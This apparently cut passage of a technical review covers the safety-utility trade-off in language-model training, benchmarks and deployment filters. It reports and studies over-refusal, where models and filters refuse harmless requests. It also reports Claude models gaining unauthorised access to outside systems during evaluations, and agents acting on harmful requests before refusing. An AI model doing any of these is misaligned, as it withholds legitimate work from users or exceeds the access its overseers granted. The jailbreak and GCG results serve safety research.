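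In OGPSA's DPO runs, recomputing the protected directions every two steps instead of every five raised resistance to jailbreaks from 72.6% to 80.6%, but lowered the IFEval score from 63.4% to 59.9%. Recomputing them every ten steps was worse on both measures. Gradient projection also did well in the arithmetic experiment by Azarbal and colleagues.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply projection to reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, NSPO, projects safety updates into the null space of general tasks, the set of changes that leave those tasks unaffected. For example, if a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a change ΔW leaves the output for x unchanged when ΔW x = 0. They prove that NSPO preserves the model's core abilities while each update still reduces the safety loss. They report better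 safety than existing methods and no loss of accuracy in mathematics, code or instruction following, using only 40% of the human-labelled safety data in a public dataset.

If accuracy stays level, the usual loss was avoidable at that level of safety. Only a sweep of other methods can show how much of that loss a well-tuned KL penalty or data mixture would also have avoided. Projection can't help when the whole safety gradient lies along protected directions. In the two-number example, protecting the direction (0.6, 0.8) would leave no safety update.

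### Training only the parts with the least conflict

A developer can leave some parts of the model untrained instead of correcting every update. In the Llama experiment described earlier, Cai and colleagues scored each attention head before training and then trained only the quarter with the lowest scores.

The score has two factors. The first compares the gradients of the safety and utility losses for head h:

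O(h) = (1 − cos φ)/2,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. O is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are opposed. The second factor comes from switching the head off and measuring how much accuracy and refusals of harmful requests change. The researchers rank all heads on both effects, from 0 to 1, and compute

S(h) = e^(accuracy rank − refusal rank).

The conflict score is O × S. A head with opposed gradients (cos φ = −0.6) and ranks of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for refusals has a score of 0.8 × 2.01, or about 1.6. A head with cos φ = 0.4 and ranks of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for refusals has a score of 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.2.

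The next table gives the utility lost per point of safety gained, measured from the model before safety training.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Random quarter | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Quarter with least conflict | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The choice of heads matters. On Llama and Qwen, the model trained on low-conflict heads dominates the one trained on the same number of high-conflict heads.

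The ratios alone don't show that the frontier shifted. With diminishing returns, any method that stops at a lower safety score will lose less utility per point of safety gained. On Qwen, training the low-conflict heads gave a safety score of 81.5 and a utility score of 73.3, while training all heads gave 88.7 and 49.9. Neither model is better on both scores, and both could lie on a single curve that gets steep above a safety score of 80. On Llama, the low-conflict model is better on both scores than the model with all heads trained, but not than the one with a random quarter trained, which scored 1.8 points higher on safety and 3.5 points lower on utility.

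The utility advantage of low-conflict heads is much smaller when both runs use PCGrad, an earlier projection method that removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with another. When Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment this way, the lead over all heads shrank from 24.6 points to 5.1 on Llama and from 23.4 points to almost zero on Qwen, although the low-conflict Qwen model was still 3.3 points safer.

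The original runs that trained all heads probably went wrong. Llama's utility score was 56.0 after training only the three quarters of heads with the least conflict, and 36.8 after training all of them. The model with all heads trained skipped its working on simple arithmetic problems and refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. Every run used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have prevented these failures.

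The conflict scores also depend on the data used to compute them. The main experiment used general-knowledge questions. With school mathematics problems instead, the lowest-conflict quarter of Llama's heads produced a utility score of 54.7, lower than the next quarter's 62.1. Cai and colleagues suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning because other heads can do the same work, so the score underrates heads that matter for reasoning.

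### Averaging the weights from before and after

A developer who has already trained a safer model can average its parameters with those of the original:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after.

Varying α from 0 to 1 traces a curve without further training. The curve bends outward if losses grow slowly at first. For example, if the utility loss is proportional to α² and the remaining safety shortfall is proportional to (1 − α)², the averaged model at α = 0.5 has 75% of the safety gain and 25% of the utility loss.

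Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) come closest to passing the test in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, with RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness data. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell. They compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on parameter changes, LoRA and other established remedies, varying each method's settings. Weight averaging had a better frontier than nearly all the others.

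Lin and colleagues also tried replaying pretraining text during RLHF. Even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, probably because the text covered only about 0.01% of the original collection. Different layers gave different trade-offs, so they chose a separate α for each block of layers, which improved the frontier further. One of their axes is the RLHF reward, which mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so this is not strictly a safety-utility frontier.

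In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had also had safety training. Some mixtures were more accurate than both original models and better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and the safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test built on machine-written hate speech.

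| Weight on the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval accuracy | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The most accurate mixture lost nearly all the safety that tuning had added and about half the tuned model's instruction-following score. Even a mixture with only 10% of the pretrained weights scored 28 points lower on safety than the tuned model. The safety shortfall therefore does not shrink smoothly, unlike in the quadratic example. On a plot of ToxiGen safety against MMLU-Pro accuracy, the mixture at 0.9 lies below the straight line between those at 0.4 and 1, so the curve dips there.

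Hu and colleagues report these safety losses and urge developers to test any mixture before using it. They add that no mixture is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their Qwen results don't quite support this, since most of the mixtures scored about 58 on ToxiGen, below the pretrained model's 60.3. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, averaging cut Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks from 95.5% to 73.4%, which is consistent with the Gemma results.

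### Changing what counts as a safe answer

Some of the trade-off comes from teaching a model that it must either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI stopped doing this when it trained GPT-5. The paper's main example is a question about the electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered one version in full and flatly refused another that asked for the same facts in a more suspicious tone. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, explained why, and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

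The new approach judges the answer instead of the request. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

The reward is the helpfulness score (h) multiplied by the safety score (s). Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful alternative. For a dangerous request, a full answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would get a reward of 0.6, so training favours it.

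Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) sets an exchange rate between them, even though the formula has no explicit penalty strength. When safety rises slightly, the reward stays constant if helpfulness falls by h/s units per unit of safety gained. A slightly unsafe answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the safe overview. A developer could vary the exchange rate by using h × sᵏ with different values of k, which would multiply the rate by k.

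To isolate the effect of safe completions, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and clearly unsafe answers were a third less common from the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

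This is good evidence that the refusal-trained model was below the frontier. Making it more permissive would probably have raised its helpfulness but lowered its safety, which was already no better. But the comparison included only one model per method, so a better-tuned refusal-trained model might have done well on both scores.

The automated results are harder to interpret. The largest gain was on malicious requests, where average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But that scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and general safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point just by adding such advice to a refusal. The helpfulness average also excludes unsafe answers. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it used to forbid, so the standard for safety changed too. The human comparison is more convincing because the reviewers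 applied their own standards to both models.

### Changing the training objective

*BSO*, whose penalty sweep bent backwards at high values, starts from a reward that subtracts C from every unsafe answer. By the derivation used earlier for the KL penalty, the best model then satisfies

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × e^{(r(a) − r(b))/β} × e^{−C(s_a − s_b)/β}

for any two answers a and b to the same prompt. Here r is the helpfulness reward, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If a is unsafe and b is safe, the last factor is e^{−C/β}, which makes a much less likely.

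BSO trains the model to match these ratios. Different ways of measuring the mismatch give different loss functions, one of which is the loss used by SafeDPO, an earlier method. SafeDPO's loss limits the influence of any one pair of answers, whereas the version of BSO used in the experiments puts ever more weight on pairs where the model does not yet favour the safe answer strongly enough. The researchers also swap the labels when people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and drop pairs where both answers are unsafe.

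BSO was tested on two small models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and each method was plotted as one point. On both models, BSO's point lies beyond the curve suggested by four older methods. But the paper reports sweeps only for BSO, varying C and the setting that controls the extra weight on the smaller model. Both of BSO's scores collapsed when the extra weight was too large. At the best C, BSO was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO, so sweeping SafeDPO's settings with the same care might close the gap.

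*BSO* also proves that, for a model with enough capacity, every loss function in its family, including SafeDPO's, has the same best solution. Any advantage over SafeDPO must therefore come from how training behaves with limited data and small models. BSO may get closer to the frontier, but the theorem gives no reason to think it can produce models that SafeDPO could not.

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports another modified objective, B-DPO. Qwen2-7B-Instruct trained with B-DPO scored 92.0% for safety on one jailbreak test, 5.5 points higher than with SafeDPO. Against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that defeats a model's safeguards, the lead was 35 points. The choice of attack can therefore greatly affect how far a method appears to move the frontier.

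### How much of the trade-off is left

These results suggest that crude training causes much of the measured trade-off. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, adding PCGrad recovered 23 of the 29 points of utility that Llama had lost in ordinary training of all heads, while lowering safety by less than one point. A model can refuse to help build a weapon without getting worse at arithmetic or reading comprehension, so better methods should keep reducing the losses on utility scores based on those skills.

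Some of the trade-off remains because the same knowledge can be used for harmless and harmful purposes. A licensed fireworks operator who asks about a firing circuit gets less help from GPT-5 than from o3, even if GPT-5 explains why. Yuan and colleagues note that most high-risk biology questions ask for this kind of knowledge. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safe completions raised helpfulness by about half a point on the four-point scale without reducing safety. But only a full and detailed answer can earn the top score, and the safety policy rules out such answers to the most dangerous questions.

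If a researcher and an attacker send exactly the same words, and the model has no other information about them, it will treat them the same way. Withholding detail to hinder the attacker therefore also hinders the researcher. No change to gradients, heads or loss functions can remove this conflict. A developer can improve the trade-off only by giving the model more information about who is asking, for example by verifying that a user works in a laboratory.

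## Comparisons across released models

Most of the sweeps so far used small models. Outsiders can't retrain the largest commercial models at different penalty strengths, so they test the models that companies release and plot them all on the same safety and utility axes. The plot shows which combinations customers can get, but it is much less useful for estimating how much utility any one developer would lose by making its own model safer.

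### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from eight families in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that looked similar. They kept the 80,000 rewrites that at least two of three other models judged safe. Their main comparison used about 1,000 of the hardest of these, such as a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, and about 600 harmful prompts.

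Among 32 models, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a model's two positions typically differed by about four places.

A simple picture of refusal helps to explain this. Suppose a language model assigns each request a suspicion score and refuses everything above a threshold t. The scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for harmless requests and at d for harmful ones. A larger d means that the model is better at telling them apart. With d = 2, lowering the threshold has these effects:

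| Threshold t | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Over-refusal added per point of safety gained, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 2.3 | – |
| 1 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 2.5 |

Lowering t moves the model along a curve with diminishing returns to safety, while raising d can improve both scores. At d = 3 and t = 1.5, the model refuses 93.3% of harmful requests and only 6.7% of harmless ones. If developers differed only in t, the correlation between the two refusal rates would be 1. If they differed mainly in d, and each set t halfway between its two averages, the correlation would be negative. A correlation of 0.89 therefore suggests that the models of 2024 differed more in caution than in their ability to recognise harm.

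Cui and colleagues also made individual models more cautious with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. Each point of added safety therefore came with about 1.6 points of over-refusal for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.5 for Mistral Large. A single correlation across models can't show this threefold difference.

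The GPT-3.5 result fits the threshold picture well. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, then

d = z(harmful refused) − z(harmless refused).

Without the system prompt, GPT-3.5 refused 62% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones, which gives d ≈ 1.4. With it, GPT-3.5 refused about 97% of harmful prompts and 68% of harmless ones, which also gives d ≈ 1.4. The system prompt seems to have made the model more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt without making it better at telling them apart. The match is only rough, because these figures are rounded and near 100% a difference of two points changes d noticeably.

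Changes between releases often followed the same pattern. The table shows the share of the hard harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Earlier model | Later model | Over-refusal, earlier → later (%) | Refusal of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 57.4 → 12.7 | fell, to 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.0 → 3.0 | fell |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.7 → 88.0 | rose |
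| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 12.7 → 12.1 | rose |

In the first three rows, developers traded one kind of error for the other, and Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and Meta. In the last row, GPT-4 dominates GPT-3.5, as expected if a more capable model has a larger d.

Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts partly because several large or recent models refused them, so the over-refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would have seen. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard prompts but 73% of the full set. Cui and colleagues also call refusal "a false binary", since a model can withhold the harmful part of an answer and still help, as in OpenAI's safe completions.

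### Why the outer edge is not one developer's frontier

The trade-off can disappear or even seem to reverse on a plot of safety against general ability. Suppose a small developer and a large one each train three models that differ only in penalty strength. As in the six-model example, safety is the percentage of harmful requests refused, and general ability is the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

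| Developer | Safety score | Utility score | Utility lost per safety point gained, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 50 | – |
| Small | 70 | 46 | 0.4 |
| Small | 80 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Large | 80 | 85 | – |
| Large | 90 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Large | 95 | 70 | 2 |

Neither developer can make its own model safer without losing utility, but comparing models across the two developers makes it look as if safety raises utility. Each developer releases its middle model, and one of the released models is 20 points safer and 34 points more useful than the other. Across all six models, the ordinary correlation between safety and utility is still +0.56.

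The positive correlation comes from the gap between the developers. The larger developer has more computing power and better data, which raise its utility scores, and it also spends more on safety training. Differences in general ability between real models are often large enough to hide the trade-off. These differences matter less on a plot of two refusal rates, where much of the variation comes from how cautious each developer chose to be. That may be why OR-Bench shows a trade-off so clearly.

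The large developer's three models form the outer edge of the six points and together dominate every model the small developer has trained. But the small developer can't reach that edge by changing its penalty strength. If it moved from a safety score of 70 to 80, it would lose 8 points of utility. It needs that figure to decide whether to make the move, and can't get it from the large developer's curve.

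The edge can also understate what a developer could achieve, because a company may have tuned its training poorly and outsiders can't tell. If the edge joined models from several companies, the slope between neighbouring models from two of them would not measure how much utility either company would have to give up for more safety.

Each point on a scatter plot of released models shows that a particular combination of safety and utility scores is achievable. The outer edge of the plot is the right frontier for a customer who can only choose among those models.

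### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its Safety Index, a much larger comparison that covers 56 models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model's refusals hold up against common ways of getting around them.

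The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. Without this matching, a model could score well by refusing anything that mentioned hacking, for example, while answering harmless questions about cooking. One score is the share of harmful requests refused, and the other is the share of harmless requests answered. The index averages the two scores but gives refusals more weight, and that weighting is a value judgement about the harms involved.

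A combined score doesn't show where a model lies on the plot. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused 96% of harmful requests and answered 84% of harmless ones would score 92, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 96%. RefusalBench, a public leaderboard from appliedscientific, instead subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on dangerous ones. These two hypothetical models would score 0.80 and 0.86 on that measure, so the less cautious one would rank higher. A model that refused everything would score 0 on RefusalBench but 67 on the weighted average. DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored 0.01 on RefusalBench because they refused almost nothing.

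The Safety Index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context. This makes scoring easier but excludes many of the requests where safety and usefulness conflict most, such as those a researcher and an attacker would word the same way. A model could score very well on the index and still have a steep trade-off on those requests.

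The testing conditions also differ between models. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' services, so any filters the developer runs around the model could affect the result. It ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters. Both choices imitate what a determined attacker would face, since an attacker can leave the filters off a downloaded model. But a developer comparing training methods learns little from a gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

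This difference complicates the comparison with general ability. Artificial Analysis plots both the Safety Index and the refusal rate against its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category that includes factual accuracy. In version 5 of that index, released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The developers of the highest-scoring models could therefore add filters during the safety tests. If refusal rates rise with intelligence, these filters and larger safety budgets could each explain part of the rise.

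Open-weight models make a fairer comparison because all of them ran without filters, but their results can still vary widely. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, tested 15 open-weight models as agents in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each model five attempts at each request in a sandbox with no internet access. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

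Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests on Arena's list and was also the top open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, so a model can be highly capable without often complying with harmful requests. This is only one model, though. Because Arena's list has no score for harmless requests, an agent that never did anything would rank first.

Repeated attempts raised the risk less than they would have if the attempts were independent. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of requests. Five independent attempts, each with a 44.2% chance of success, would have given about 95%. The model must therefore have refused some requests fairly consistently, as model B did in the earlier example of retries, and complied with others most of the time.

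Arena also found that agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, an agent took an action before refusing. A refusal rate based only on the final answer would miss those actions.

### One company's releases

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between developers, though each release still changes many things at once. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, a programming tool, but also refused more harmless ones. In the threshold picture, this looks like a lower t, possibly combined with a change in d.

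Anthropic's most capable models allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same underlying model offered under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. When a filter on Fable blocks a request, a less capable model may answer instead.

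These filters target only some subjects, so over-refusal rates can differ widely between tests that cover different subjects. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, where the filters flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

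Anthropic has since both loosened and tightened the filters. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). For Fable 5.1, released in September, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. They still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A more capable model can do more damage if a filter misses an attack, so a developer may reasonably choose a stricter setting for it. On a plot across releases, the resulting loss of usefulness would look as if greater capability had caused it.

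The effect of safety filters is easier to see when the models compared have the same weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity filters that triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking. This is direct evidence that one developer gives up utility for safety, but a comparison of two settings shows only the total loss, not how much utility is lost for each gain in safety. Anthropic could trace the trade-off curve without retraining by varying the filters' threshold and measuring missed attacks and lost benchmark points at each setting.

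Such a curve would also depend on the fallback model, which takes over when a filter triggers. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A stricter filter would send more requests to that model, so beyond some point, further tightening might lower utility without stopping any more attacks.

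## How measurement changes the shape of the curve

A flawed test can raise or lower a safety-utility curve. It can also add a bend where none exists, or make identical models appear to trade safety for utility.

### Ceilings

A refusal rate can't go above 100%, so gains measured in percentage points must shrink as a model gets close to it. In this invented sweep, each step cuts failures tenfold and lowers utility by two points:

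| Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) | Utility score | Utility lost per safety point gained | Utility lost per tenfold cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 80 | – | – |
| 99 | 1 | 78 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 76 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 74 | 22 | 2 |

The curve for the four models ends in a near-vertical drop when utility is plotted against the refusal rate. The same models form a straight line when utility is plotted against the failure rate on a log scale, where every tenfold reduction covers the same distance.

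The right scale depends on the harm. If each failure does about the same damage and the damage adds up, the ordinary scale is correct. Out of a million harmful requests, the first step prevents 90,000 failures, the next 9,000 and the last 900. Each step lowers utility by the same two points, so the diminishing returns are real.

A log scale is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs on average 10 attempts to succeed against the first model, 100 against the second, 1,000 against the third and 10,000 against the fourth, so each step multiplies the attacker's work by ten.

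When a single success would be a catastrophe, a developer should plot the probability of at least one success, because neither scale suits this kind of harm. Suppose 100 people each make one serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, where f is a model's failure rate. Across the four models, this probability falls from almost 100% to 63%, then 9.5%, then 1%. The middle step removes 54 percentage points of risk, more than the step before or after it, so returns to safety rise before they diminish.

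Replotting also shows how much of a bend comes from the ceiling. Among the six invented models at the start, the exchange rate rose more than 200-fold from the first step to the last. The utility lost per halving of failures rose roughly 39-fold, from about 1.5 points to 57, so most of that bend would remain after a change of scale. AlignBeam's curve also levels off on both scales, because the share of harmful requests it answered stayed between 9% and 10% over the last increase in its mixing weight.

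Utility tests have ceilings as well. If nearly every model in a sweep scores close to 100% on an easy benchmark, the curve will look flat even if the safer models have become worse at harder work.

### How many prompts a test needs

If a model fails on a share p of harmful prompts, the probability that it passes n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is

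0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If a model fails on each prompt independently with probability p, it gets a perfect score on an n-prompt test with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on average once in 100 prompts would therefore get a perfect score on a 300-prompt test about one time in 20. Setting the probability of a perfect score to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 300 prompts can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures to rule out rates above 0.1%.

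Comparing two models takes many more. To tell failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the number of prompts needed per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the formula gives

7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001 ≈ 23,500.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts needed per model |
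|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed to compare their failure rates. If the safer model fails only where the other one also fails, about 8,000 prompts would be enough to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% one. Reworded copies of one request add less information than independent prompts, so a test that uses them needs more prompts.

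Published tests are usually much smaller. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used unsafe prompts from four benchmarks, 200 to 700 from each. Even all 1,840 together are too few to reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, unless the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. The slope of a frontier is therefore least certain at the safe end, where failures are rarest.

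Some serious failures are too rare for ordinary tests to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of them, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity besides the fourth. In many of those transcripts the model had no way to reach an outside system, so the results don't imply a rate of one in 120 million. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet. A test without that mistake might have shown no failures, however large it was.

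A small test gives more information when its prompts are harder. Jailbreaks can raise failure rates to 10% or 20%, and at those rates a few hundred prompts are enough to compare two models. But the resulting curve describes behaviour under attack, and its shape may be different for ordinary requests.

### Picking the best of many noisy runs

Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true refusal rate of 90%, and tests each on 500 prompts. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model will appear to refuse about 92.5% of prompts on average. A frontier drawn through models selected this way therefore overstates their true refusal rates.

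Noise in two scores can even create a frontier from nothing. Suppose the 20 models are also equally useful, and the errors in the two scores are independent. Rank the models by measured safety. The one in place k is undominated only if it has the highest measured utility of the top k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of undominated models is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

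The line through those three or four models must slope downwards, because otherwise one model would dominate another. The edge of a cloud of normally distributed errors also tends to bulge outwards. So the plot would probably show a trade-off, perhaps with diminishing returns, even though the 20 models don't differ.

To remove this bias, the developer can pick the undominated models on one set of prompts and questions, score them again on a separate set, and plot only the new scores. In the example, the winner's refusal rate would fall back to about 90%. If some of the chosen models now look dominated, the developer should still plot them, because dropping them based on the new scores would bring the bias back.

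Retesting a model on fresh prompts corrects for luck in testing but not for luck in training. A single training run may produce a model that really is better than the method usually produces. A developer who plans to release that model can rely on that advantage, but a researcher who wants to claim that the method is better needs more training runs with different seeds.

### Scores that overlap

If the people or models grading helpfulness also reward caution, the trade-off will look milder than it is. Suppose each point of safety S adds w points to the helpfulness grade, so the plot shows U + wS instead of U. The plotted exchange rate is then lower than the true rate by w everywhere on the curve.

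With w = 0.5, the utility scores of the six invented models change from 80, 79, 76, 70, 60 and 45 to 110, 116.5, 118.5, 115.5, 107 and 92.5. The first two increases in penalty strength now seem to raise both safety and utility, so the third model appears to dominate the first two, although all six are on the true frontier. Plaut removed references to safety from the helpfulness instructions to avoid this problem. An over-optimised proxy reward causes the opposite error, making extra safety appear to reduce utility more than it does.

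### Safety scores that measure something else

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more basic fault in a safety score, which partly measured whether the model could still write a sentence. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to evaluate the models' answers to the 1,840 unsafe prompts.

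Two of the datasets, ARC and BoolQ, require a single letter or word as the answer, and some of the models trained on them began answering everything that way. One replied "FALSE" to a user who wanted help destroying the evidence of a murder. Such replies don't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe, probably because they looked nothing like its training data.

This can badly distort a frontier. After ordinary fine-tuning on ARC, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B answered 86.9% of the ARC questions correctly. Llama Guard rated 48.7% of its answers to unsafe prompts as harmful, up from 27.0% before training. A reader of the plot would conclude that learning school science had made the model dangerous. The problem doesn't show up in the accuracy score, because ARC asks for single-letter answers.

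Correcting the judge to rate every meaningless reply as safe would give a broken model an excellent safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers to safety prompts, which shows whether the model still writes coherent text.

Even for coherent models, the choice of test could reverse the result. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on prompts from SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. Counting refusals instead of harmful answers also changed the results. Models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because some safe answers aren't refusals. For the smallest Llama model, compliance and harmfulness sometimes moved in opposite directions during training.

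The same experiments tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. For each layer, it treats the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training as a safety direction, and projects a new update onto that direction if the update points far enough away from it. The table gives accuracy on the task, then the percentage of harmful answers.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | Qwen-3-8B, science |
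|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9 / 5.1 | 57.7 / 27.0 | 23.7 / 6.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5 / 6.9 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 77.7 / 5.7 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8 / 3.2 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
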